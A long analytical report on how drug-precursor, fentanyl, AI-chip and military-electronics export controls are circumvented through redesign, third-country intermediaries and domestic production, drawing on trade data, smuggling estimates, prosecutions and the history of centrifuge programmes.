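Controls had a clearer effect when producers had no substitute ready. Around 2008, restrictions on the main MDMA precursors coincided with a marked shortage of the drug in Europe, and dealers sold ecstasy tablets containing other stimulants. Designer replacements for the precursors first appeared in 2010 and reached Dutch laboratories in 2015.

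### Listing a family of precursors

Glycidic derivatives, a group of BMK substitutes, show the limits of a regional list. They emerged in 2012, and the EU listed the acid and its methyl ester in 2020. Yet in 2023 authorities in the EU seized 66 tonnes of glycidic derivatives, far more than they had ever seized of APAAN. The Commission says this was because the derivatives were not yet under international control and so remained highly available.

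Governments then tried listing related chemicals together. The EU added a series of esters (close variants of the same acid) in January 2024. In March the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control 16 designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs. No authority had ever detected most of the 16. China, where many of the shipments came from, controlled all esters of the two parent acids from 1 September. The UN listing took effect on 3 December, more than eight months after the vote.

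EU seizures of glycidic BMK derivatives dropped to 21.6 tonnes in 2024. EUDA credits the international listing for the wider fall in precursor seizures that year, but the listing was in force for only the last four weeks of the year. The European and Chinese measures fit the dates better, and suppliers may have acted in anticipation. Seizures were also exceptionally high in 2023, and the 2024 total of 64 tonnes was still above the ten-year average of 54.

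INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the annual report of the UN's drug control board, recorded no new alternatives by November 2024, unlike after earlier controls. Spain seized the two tonnes of unlisted BMK alternatives in 2025, so suppliers took 12 to 23 months from the EU listing to get around it. Two tonnes is little compared with 66, and the family listing may have forced suppliers into a less convenient redesign. But EUDA was only due to assess the new chemicals in 2026. According to EUDA's announcement, the agency assessed the previous nine in 2025, and the EU set 18 September 2026 as the start of controls on them. On that schedule, suppliers would have until some time in 2027 before controls on the new chemicals began.

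### Fentanyl and its relatives

Producers can redesign the finished drug as well as its ingredients. Small changes to the fentanyl molecule produce analogues, many with similar effects. Until February 2018, US authorities mostly had to list each analogue after it reached the market. The DEA then temporarily controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by particular changes to fentanyl's structure. Congress made the class control permanent in July 2025. China introduced its own on 1 May 2019. Under both rules, a new variant that fits the definition is illegal from the day someone makes it.

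China's rule mattered more for supply, because Chinese sellers had been mailing finished fentanyl and its analogues to North America. Canada received these shipments too. Health Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada* counts what government laboratories found in samples from police and public health officials:

| Year | Fentanyl | Fentanyl analogues | Fentanyl precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
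| 2018 | 8,182 | 1,946 | 76 |
| 2019 | 10,791 | 2,195 | 14 |
| 2020 | 13,348 | 850 | 58 |
| 2021 | 16,325 | 1,040 | 205 |
| 2022 | 15,259 | 1,848 | 235 |
| 2023 | 13,355 | 6,493 | 140 |
| 2024 | 10,232 | 10,659 | 88 |

Detections of fentanyl analogues fell by 61% in the first full year after China's ban, were close to their old level by 2022, and overtook those of fentanyl in 2024. The early drop is consistent with the ban working, though the pandemic disrupted shipping in the same year. Detections of fentanyl itself kept rising until 2021 and then fell, but the combined count of fentanyl and its analogues roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024. These samples are therefore no evidence that the ban reduced the total supply of these opioids. The later surge in analogues shows a limit of any rule that covers a whole class of products. Such a rule removes the legal advantage of a new variant,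 but a producer who is already breaking the law may have other reasons to make one. Canadian police found two laboratories making fentanyl analogues in 2024.

Precursors became more common in the samples as the analogues declined. Health Canada interprets this as a shift from importing finished fentanyl to importing the ingredients and making the drug in Canada. The samples are not representative of the market, but police findings support this interpretation. Of the 52 fentanyl laboratories and related sites that police found between 2018 and 2024, 35 were synthesis sites.

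Suppliers then redesigned the precursors. The UN controlled two fentanyl precursors in October 2017, three more in November 2022 (61 months later) and another two in December 2024 (25 months after that). Canada tried to get ahead of suppliers in May 2019 by controlling classes of chemicals related to three precursors, but the classes did not cover every variant. A chemical that Canada did not list until September 2022 appeared in 27 samples in 2020, 8 to 19 months after the classes took effect.

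Some of the trade also moved to opioids outside the fentanyl class. INCB describes a general shift to uncontrolled drugs with similar effects as governments have controlled more synthetic substances. The clearest likely example is the nitazenes, potent opioids with a different chemical structure from fentanyl. According to UNODC, at least three nitazenes were among the most widespread newly emerged drugs in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 the UN was still placing nitazenes under control individually, and it added two that month (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026). The timing is consistent with fentanyl controls pushing dealers to nitazenes, but a potent opioid that is easy to mail would attract dealers even without a ban on its rivals.

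### Chips built to the threshold

The US rules on AI chips cover a class of chips defined by performance. A company that redesigns a chip to fall below the threshold is obeying the law, so it can work openly and use its best engineers.

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for exports to China of chips that met two conditions at once. The first was a score for computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP):

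TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed.

The rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia offered the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but a link speed of 400. The A800 was reported in November, one month after the rule. Nvidia may have had more than two months to prepare it, since the US government had told the company in late August that the A100 would need a licence.

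The H800 followed in March 2023. It kept the TPP of the newer H100, about 15,800, but had a link of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The slower link is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, because they have to exchange results constantly. But buyers mainly wanted computing power, and the rule did not reduce that.

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 triggered the control by itself. The department also restricted weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise companies could have sold many small chips in place of one large one. The density limit was 1.6 for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, and 3.2 for those between 1,600 and 2,400.

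Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Its specifications circulated in November 2023, within a month of the rule, and Chinese distributors were taking orders by early February 2024.

| Compliant chip | Original | Time from rule to product | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 1 month | A third of link speed, no computing power |
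| H800 | H100 | 5 months | 56% of link speed, almost no computing power for AI |
| H20 | H100 | Under 1 month to specifications, about 3.5 months to orders | 85% of computing power |

Redesigning chips to fall outside the second rule sacrificed much more performance, because the rule targeted the feature that buyers valued. A chemist can change a precursor's legal identity and later recover the same drug, but a chip designer can't get below a limit on computing power without giving up computing power. The rule didn't limit memory speed, however, and the H20 moves data to and from its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can produce text, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was poor for training them.

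Nvidia moved faster than the regulators in both rounds. The regulators took 12 months to close the first gap and 18 months to act on the second. They acted on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link speed.

That restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chipmakers. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and on 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. It also requires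 independent testing in the United States and caps each product's shipments to China at half its US volume.

The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20, and Nvidia did not have to redesign anything to qualify. If large numbers reached China, this decision would undo most of the performance loss that the 2023 rule imposed. As of late February 2026, Washington had approved small quantities, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Because the policy changed so soon, we can learn little from the H20's history about how long a stable performance limit would last. Smuggling also weakened the limits while they were in force.

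### What a class definition gains and costs

Unlike an item list based on past seizures, a class definition can cover a product before anyone has made it. How much more it covers depends on the wording. The European Commission tested this on a list of about 110 possible designer precursors. Defining them as families of derivatives would add 56 substances but miss 18 of those on the list. A general chemical formula would cover 173 substances, including 73 that were not on the list, and miss only six.

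These counts measure legal coverage, and any effect on drug production is much harder to predict. The Commission estimated that its proposed reform, which would allow bans on whole families of chemicals, could reduce the availability of precursors to drug makers by 60%. Its own review board asked for evidence behind that figure, and the Commission emphasized the caveats more in its revised assessment. As of June 2026, the EU had not adopted the reform.

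The burden on legitimate users depends mainly on whether anything in the class has a lawful use. Designer precursors have almost none outside research, so banning them takes little away from industry, but companies still have to check their catalogues. The Commission estimates that about 1,200 firms would do so, each spending one or two hours on a new substance that has a standard registration number and 7 to 12 hours on one that has to be identified another way. At €36 to €320 per firm, adding one substance would cost the industry between about €43,000 and €384,000. Banning a broad family multiplies the number of substances to check, and many of them have no registration number.

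Wider definitions also catch useful chemicals. The Commission found that a family rule for one group of amphetamine derivatives would inevitably include substances with legal uses, because the group was so hard to define. Canada controls the "analogues and derivatives" of several precursors, which covers a lot but leaves companies to work out what counts, while Mexico worked with its chemical industry to name each derivative of one precursor. Mexico's list tells companies exactly what the law covers, but it also tells people trying to avoid the law. Class control of fentanyl-related substances also restricts research on untested compounds that may be harmless or medically useful.

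Performance limits on chips have similar side effects. The 2023 computing power threshold of 4,800 covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. By the end of December, just over two months later, Nvidia had launched a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores.

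## Buying controlled parts through third countries

A buyer who wants the original part rather than a redesigned one can try to get it through someone still allowed to buy it. Russian importers have obtained Western electronics this way since 2022, and Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia chips that the United States bars them from buying. Russia's imports recovered within months, at least by value. Chip smuggling took a year or two to reach a large scale, but by the end of 2025 it may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power.

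### How a part reaches a barred buyer

Most electronic parts pass through several companies even when nobody is evading controls. A manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to smaller traders, who sell to factories. To get around a control, a barred buyer adds one or more companies in a country that doesn't enforce it. The manufacturer sees an ordinary sale, for example to a trader in Hong Kong, and may never learn where the part went next.

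Feldstein and Brauer (2024), in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, point out that Russian importers already had foreign suppliers and only needed to put a trader in between. US officials can blacklist that trader, but they admit they can't keep up with new shell companies.

Intermediaries also move the goods out of reach of the governments that restrict them. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) traced Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods, an earlier version of the CHP list, from January to October 2023. The table shows how much of this trade, by value, still involved coalition countries at each stage.

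| Stage | Share in coalition countries |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% |
| Factory | 20.9% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Country that shipped the goods to Russia | 4.8% |

Almost half of the goods came from coalition companies, but less than 5% were shipped to Russia from places where coalition customs officers could have stopped them.

Each intermediary wants a margin, and a larger one if it risks prosecution or sanctions. Longer routes also add freight, insurance and delay. Bilousova's team found chains with up to five intermediaries. Prices rose 2.2-fold for Analog Devices products and 2.6-fold for Texas Instruments products. Both are American chipmakers whose parts turn up in almost every type of Russian weapon. If five intermediaries each added the same percentage, markups of 17% and 21% would produce those increases (1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2 and 1.21⁵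 ≈ 2.6). The real markups were probably smaller, because Russia may also have switched to more advanced chips and world prices were rising.

A longer chain of middlemen hides the buyer better, but it also includes more people who can get caught, talk to the police or disappear with the money.

### Russian imports since 2022

Russia stocked up before the invasion. Its imports of battlefield goods were unusually high in the last quarter of 2021. Purchases of the most sensitive microchips from the Netherlands, its main supplier, rose from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021. Bilousova's team took the monthly averages below from Russian customs records.

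| Period | Battlefield goods, $ million a month | Compared with the average before the controls |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | 1,040 | |
| October to December 2021 only | 1,590 | +53% |
| March to July 2022 | 565 | −46% |
| August to December 2022 | 1,040 | 0% |
| January to October 2023 | 932 | −10% |

Direct sales from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland collapsed almost at once, while South Korea and Taiwan kept selling until early 2023. Chinese suppliers then filled much of the gap. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Hong Kong mattered more for chips. In Bilousova's data, companies in mainland China and Hong Kong together made 69% of final sales of battlefield goods to Russia in 2023.

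Russian customs records have been incomplete since 2023. According to its trading partners' figures, Russia's total imports had not recovered to their pre-war value by October 2025, when the usable data ended.

Within that total, trade through individual countries rose and fell quickly. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that monthly imports of one group of electronic goods from India rose from no more than $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about financing such trade, and by September the imports had fallen to $7 million. Malaysia's sales of bearings and optical parts also peaked that August, at $20 million, and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Threatening banks evidently reduces trade through one country quickly, although some of the trade probably moved elsewhere.

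How much Russia recovered also depended on the product. It never fully replaced its Dutch microchips, even with Hong Kong's help. Imports of bearings and optical parts probably fell little, because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand took over from European suppliers. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of CHP goods whose imports have risen since the controls began. Bilousova's team had expected them to be easier to control than chips, because large machines are hard to smuggle and easy to track. But China makes machine tools and never joined the coalition, so Russia had less need to smuggle them.

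### Why estimates of Russia's losses disagree

KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, published both the study that found battlefield imports only 10% below their old level and the trackers that found they had fallen by more than half. Other estimates are just as far apart. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found a fall of about 40%. *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (The Moscow Times) relays a Reuters finding that the declared value of Russia's chip imports had "risen sharply", while the US Commerce Department thought Russia's access to chips had dropped by nearly 70%. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that suppliers outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost volume for 73% of strategic products.

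| Estimate | Records | Goods | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs | 45 product codes | January–October 2023 with January 2021–February 2022 | Value down 10% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Trading partners | 50 product codes | Wartime, up to late 2025, with pre-war level | Value down by more than half for an extended period |
| Simola | Trading partners | Battlefield goods | First half of 2023 with first half of 2021 | Value down about 40% |
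| Reuters | Russian customs | Chips only | April–October 2022 with before the invasion | Value up sharply |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Both | CHP goods | 2023 with 2021 | Volume fully replaced for 73% of products |

The researchers disagree mostly because they used different records. For similar goods in the same year, Simola added up what other countries reported selling to Russia, while Bilousova's team used what Russian importers declared. The trading partners' records leave out the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's CHP imports in 2023. Risinger and Hilgenstock's figure of 97–98% coverage is for all Russian imports, so coverage may be lower for goods that people have a reason to hide. When they compared the two kinds of records, they found that partners, especially China and Hong Kong, report noticeably fewer CHP exports than Russia receives. They conclude that their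 own method "systematically undercounts" evasion, so a fall of more than half is probably an overestimate.

The 10% fall depends on a baseline that includes the stockpiling of late 2021. Without those three months, imports before the controls averaged about $890 million a month, slightly below the 2023 figure of $932 million. The 2023 figure is uncertain, because Bilousova's team also give a total of $8.77 billion for the ten months, or $877 million a month. With either figure, Russia was spending within 5% of its ordinary level.

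But Russia could spend more and still get fewer chips. In a separate analysis of companies whose parts Ukrainians keep finding in Russian weapons, Bilousova's team found that Russia spent 33% more on their semiconductors in 2023 than before the controls. That fits what Reuters reported. If all these companies' prices had risen as steeply as those of Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, Russia would have been getting 40–49% fewer chips for a third more money. This estimate is rough because some of the increase may have paid for better chips.

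The finding that 73% of products were fully replaced gives every product category equal weight, whether it is worth a few million dollars or hundreds of millions. Total imports can therefore stay down even when most categories recover. Simola found that imports of some goods more than doubled, while imports of others, such as aircraft navigation instruments, nearly disappeared. Russia had replaced less than half of the processors and controllers it lost.

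The estimated amount of supply the controls denied depends heavily on the choice of records. By the customs figures, Russia imported about $3.5 billion less over the first 20 months than it would have at the old rate, a loss of a little over three months' worth of imports. If imports had stayed at half the old rate for all 20 months, the loss would have been ten months' worth.

The customs records are probably the better guide for 2022 and 2023. They imply that the value of imports took 5 to 10 months to recover, while quantities probably remained well below their old level. Imports may then have declined a second time. Between July and October 2023, imports from the companies whose parts turn up in weapons averaged $242 million a month, 40% less than before the controls. No complete records exist to show how large this second decline was.

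Russia's weapons output still grew. The Ukrainian government estimates that Russian factories made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month by the end of 2023. They might have made more with free access to parts, but the military could outbid civilian buyers for the parts that arrived. It could also use less advanced chips. Feldstein and Brauer note that chips from household appliances are often good enough for cruise missiles and tanks.

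### How Russia can pay both 300% and under 50% extra

Risinger and Hilgenstock's two premiums can both be correct because the higher one is measured against what China's other customers pay and the lower one against the world price.

Suppose China charges Russia $40 for a part that it sells to other customers for $10, a premium of 300%. Manufacturers elsewhere charge more than China usually does, so the world average is $30. Russia buys three of the parts from China at $40 each and one from another country at $24. It pays $36 on average, only 20% above the world average.

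Real prices differ from those in this example, but both of its features appear in the data. Chinese goods tend to be cheap, and Russia pays non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price for wireless and navigation equipment and very little extra for discrete electronic components. These are the two most valuable groups on the list. The averages also weight goods by quantity, so cheap parts that sell in large numbers count for more than expensive machines.

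The 300% premium only partly matched the timing of the controls. It rose briefly in early 2022, doubled once China began selling much larger volumes in 2023, and didn't jump when the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions that December. Chinese sellers seem to have raised prices more because Russia was running out of alternatives than because evasion was becoming riskier.

Emlinger and Lefebvre come closer to isolating the effect of the war and the sanctions. They compared how the price of the same product from the same country changed for Russia and for other buyers. For strategic goods from countries outside the coalition, Russia's price rose by 122% relative to the price for other buyers. This combines a rise of about 45% in exporters' prices with a 53% rise in the ratio of the price on arrival to the price at departure (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.2). They attribute the second rise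 to transport and insurance, but 53% seems high for freight alone and may include intermediaries' markups.

Simola found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. By the first half of 2023, the typical Chinese price for 34 battlefield and other dual-use goods had risen by 78% for Russia and 12% for everyone else, an increase of about 60% for Russia relative to other buyers.

Part of the loss to Russia is in quality, which price premiums don't measure. In 2021 Russia paid 78% more for products from coalition countries than for products of the same type from elsewhere, presumably because the coalition products were better. Switching to the cheaper products lowers the average price Russia pays, so the overall premium can be low even though Russia is getting worse products.

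### How chip smuggling to China grew

Nvidia's chips took longer to reach China illegally in large numbers. In the first year of the US controls, smugglers had little incentive because Nvidia could legally sell chips adapted to the rules. The US tightened the controls in October 2023. In an analysis late that year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still judged the volume of smuggling to be fairly low.

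The most detailed estimate since then comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The paper measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Year | Chips smuggled (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval for H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
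| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

(Medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly.)

The computing power smuggled tripled in a year, but the number of chips rose by only two thirds. The rest of the increase came from smugglers switching from the H100 generation to Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. Smugglers of AI chips can therefore move more computing power in the same number of boxes, an advantage that smugglers of bearings don't have.

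Policy also contributed to the smuggling. While the United States blocked the H20 between April and July 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch cites. Epoch's 2024 estimate rises steadily from quarter to quarter, but Epoch derived that pattern from Nvidia's production figures, so it isn't evidence of how fast the smuggling networks themselves grew.

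Epoch's total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents would be a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. China's whole stock, including smuggled chips, would then be roughly 9% of the world total.

### How reliable the smuggling estimate is

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts from the point where chips leave legal trade. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and divided the result by the share of smuggling it thinks comes to light. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

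The second estimate is based on the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends of the two 2024 ranges gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

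The weakest assumption is the detection rate. Epoch puts it at 25%, with a range of 10–80%, although a footnote in the same report gives 10–60%. If the credible cases add up to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80% implies a true total of 125,000, and a rate of 10% implies a million. Epoch based its choice partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

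The two methods roughly agree, but they are not independent. Several press cases appear in both, and the resale method borrows from an earlier CNAS model. Averaging the methods also narrows the final interval, which is justified only if they don't share errors. I suspect the real uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The shared model also limits how much support the earlier estimate gives. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year. CNAS did collect some evidence of its own, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but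 CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports a much smaller count. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly, so its figures don't contradict Epoch's, but they show how little of the estimated total researchers can trace in public records.

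### Prosecutions and new rules in late 2026

Two cases make up 89% of the computing power on Epoch's list. One concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors date the start of the scheme to around October 2023. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Epoch notes that in the original indictment prosecutors explicitly placed only $510 million of the servers in China, although they evidently believed that most of the servers went there.

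The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counted the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled and added them to its count for the Super Micro servers, because it thought a different company had bought those servers.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on 8 December, alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", among others. This makes it more plausible that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, but it also means Epoch may have counted some of them twice. If the two cases overlapped completely, the list would shrink from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

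Other cases raise the total. In October, federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company, whom they accuse of smuggling $300 million of Nvidia servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Epoch compiled its list before the arrest.

Not all diverted servers reach their destination, and inspections can fail to show where they went. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Taiwanese indictment in which 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China. It also reports US prosecutors' claim that Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025 without realising they were dummies. Deceptions like this are one reason CNAS wants chips to include a way to verify their location.

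Regulators have been slow to close the routes. On 19 November 2026, three years after the Super Micro scheme allegedly began, the United States started requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes all five countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The same rule restricts computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Money is part of the problem. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported deals, more than twice what the Bureau spends each year on enforcing export controls.

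The licence requirement exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if exporters report the sales. This exemption could become the next gap in the controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

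### Russia and China compared

| | Battlefield goods in Russia | AI chips in China |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the control | February 2022 | October 2022, tightened October 2023 |
| Workaround time | At most 8 months, probably 1 or 2 | At most 15 months |
| Recovery time | 5 to 10 months by value, longer by quantity | Unknown; smuggling reached a large scale one to two years after the tightening |
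| Residual cost | Prices up 60–120% relative to other buyers, often for lower quality | Resale at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price |

The workaround times are upper limits, because the first successful evasion rarely leaves a public record. The limit for Russia comes from Reuters' customs data on goods that arrived through Hong Kong and Turkey between April and October 2022, and the limit for China comes from the shipments that C4ADS dates to 2023.

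To calculate a recovery time for AI chips, we would need to estimate how many China would have bought without the controls, and none of these studies does that. Demand for AI computing has grown so fast that the number bought before October 2022 can't serve as a baseline. Chinese companies could have three times as many chips as in 2022 and still have far fewer than they wanted.

The residual cost is also less certain for chips. Epoch's markup of 1.5 to 2 times comes from a few reported deals, and one of those resold $180 million of equipment for only $230 million. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. At that point, the controls had apparently not made computing scarce enough to raise prices for ordinary customers.

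Russia recovered faster partly because thousands of traders already dealt in the ordinary parts it needed, and China could make many of them itself. Nvidia's best chips come from one company. The largest alleged scheme to obtain them depended on a front company that could plausibly order billions of dollars of equipment and on insiders at a server maker, and such arrangements take time to set up.

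Chip smuggling may be easier to disrupt than the trade in battlefield goods to Russia. The largest seller in that trade accounted for less than 2% of it in 2023, so sanctioning that seller would have changed little. If chip smuggling is as concentrated as Epoch's list suggests, a few successful prosecutions could remove much of the supply. But the list may overstate the concentration, because prosecutors and reporters are most likely to notice big schemes. Journalists who looked inside China in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, many of them small.

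## Making the controlled part at home

A buyer who can neither redesign a controlled part nor get one from abroad can still try to make it. For a simple chemical such as BMK, this takes little more than a laboratory. For advanced technology, it is usually the slowest way around a control. Nvidia took no more than five months to release chips that complied with new rules, and Russian importers found new suppliers about as fast. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, lost access to American technology in 2019 and took about four years to release a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

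Most of that time is spent getting the specialised machines, pure enough materials and trained workers needed to make the first part. Governments can restrict all of these. The workers also need know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to tell why a batch failed. They learn it from someone who already has it or from their own mistakes, so a stolen blueprint doesn't provide it.

Making a controlled part at home is the slowest way around the control, but it also has the most lasting effect, because the country's engineers learn how to make the part. A foreign government can't easily take that skill away, whereas police can close a smuggling route by arresting the smugglers.

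### How quickly countries built centrifuges

The longest record of this route is for the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for power stations or bombs. Kemp (2014) examined twenty countries' programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (International Security) and argued that nearly every state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, reports in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that independent programmes took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Australia, with three to six people, was the slowest at almost six years. By Kemp's count, 14 of the 20 countries succeeded without foreign assistance.

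But these countries had earlier work to draw on. The Soviet Union perfected the basic design in 1953, eight years after the war, with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. When the scientists went home in 1956, they remembered its principles. Within about a year, American intelligence had interviewed one of them, West Germany had hired two, and Dutch designers had learned the main ideas from one at a conference. The US government later paid one of them to rebuild the machine, and published the results before it tried to classify the field worldwide. Most later programmes built on that work. The 25 months therefore measure how long it took to reproduce a design after the most important knowledge had already spread.

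The average also leaves out failures. Libya worked on centrifuges for at least 16 years and never succeeded. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp attributed the failure to Libya's own institutions and said that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. A finished design is also an early step. Pakistan had a stolen one in 1975 but could not produce enough uranium for roughly one bomb every two years until around 1983.

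### Whether supply controls delayed nuclear programmes

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, read the history very differently. They found that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". They expected developing countries to keep relying on illegal imports. Wood had earlier co-written an article on centrifuges with Kemp, so the disagreement is probably not about the physics.

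Part of the difference comes from counting different countries. Kemp's twenty countries include Australia, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a bomb. Albright and his colleagues counted states that wanted weapons, many of which had weaker industries and more trouble buying things openly. For Iran and North Korea, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) also describes illicit foreign purchases as crucial.

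Kemp replies that a state can use foreign help without needing it. China, India, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had centrifuge programmes before they received any. Some of the help was bad. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor and later sold them on, supplied drawings of an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked key manufacturing specifications. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster with a simpler machine of its own. Only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help that was both sound and early enough to matter, and it came from experienced German engineers. This is good evidence that unwritten know-how matters, since the engineers could supply what drawings leave out.

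Still, many governments kept taking the risk of buying abroad, which is odd if building centrifuges at home was as easy as the 25-month average suggests. They may have misjudged their own abilities, or found buying quicker than Kemp allows. Either way, controls on those purchases could delay such governments. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a review of procurement cases, found that how much help a state received depended partly on how well export controls worked and partly on luck. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* cites evidence that sanctions and other pressure slowed Iran, although it continued to enrich uranium and install centrifuges.

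Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the UN's nuclear agency, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp accepts that controls make the work harder and limit access to high-performance machines, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Controls have delayed some states, especially badly organised ones, but have not stopped a competent state that was willing to do the work itself. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months controls add, because poor management and a shortage of parts slow a programme in much the same way.

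Controls on purchases also help governments find out about a programme. Much of what American intelligence knew about Libya's programme came from watching its dealings with Khan. By contrast, the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. A control that pushes a country into making everything itself may therefore leave other governments knowing less about its programme.

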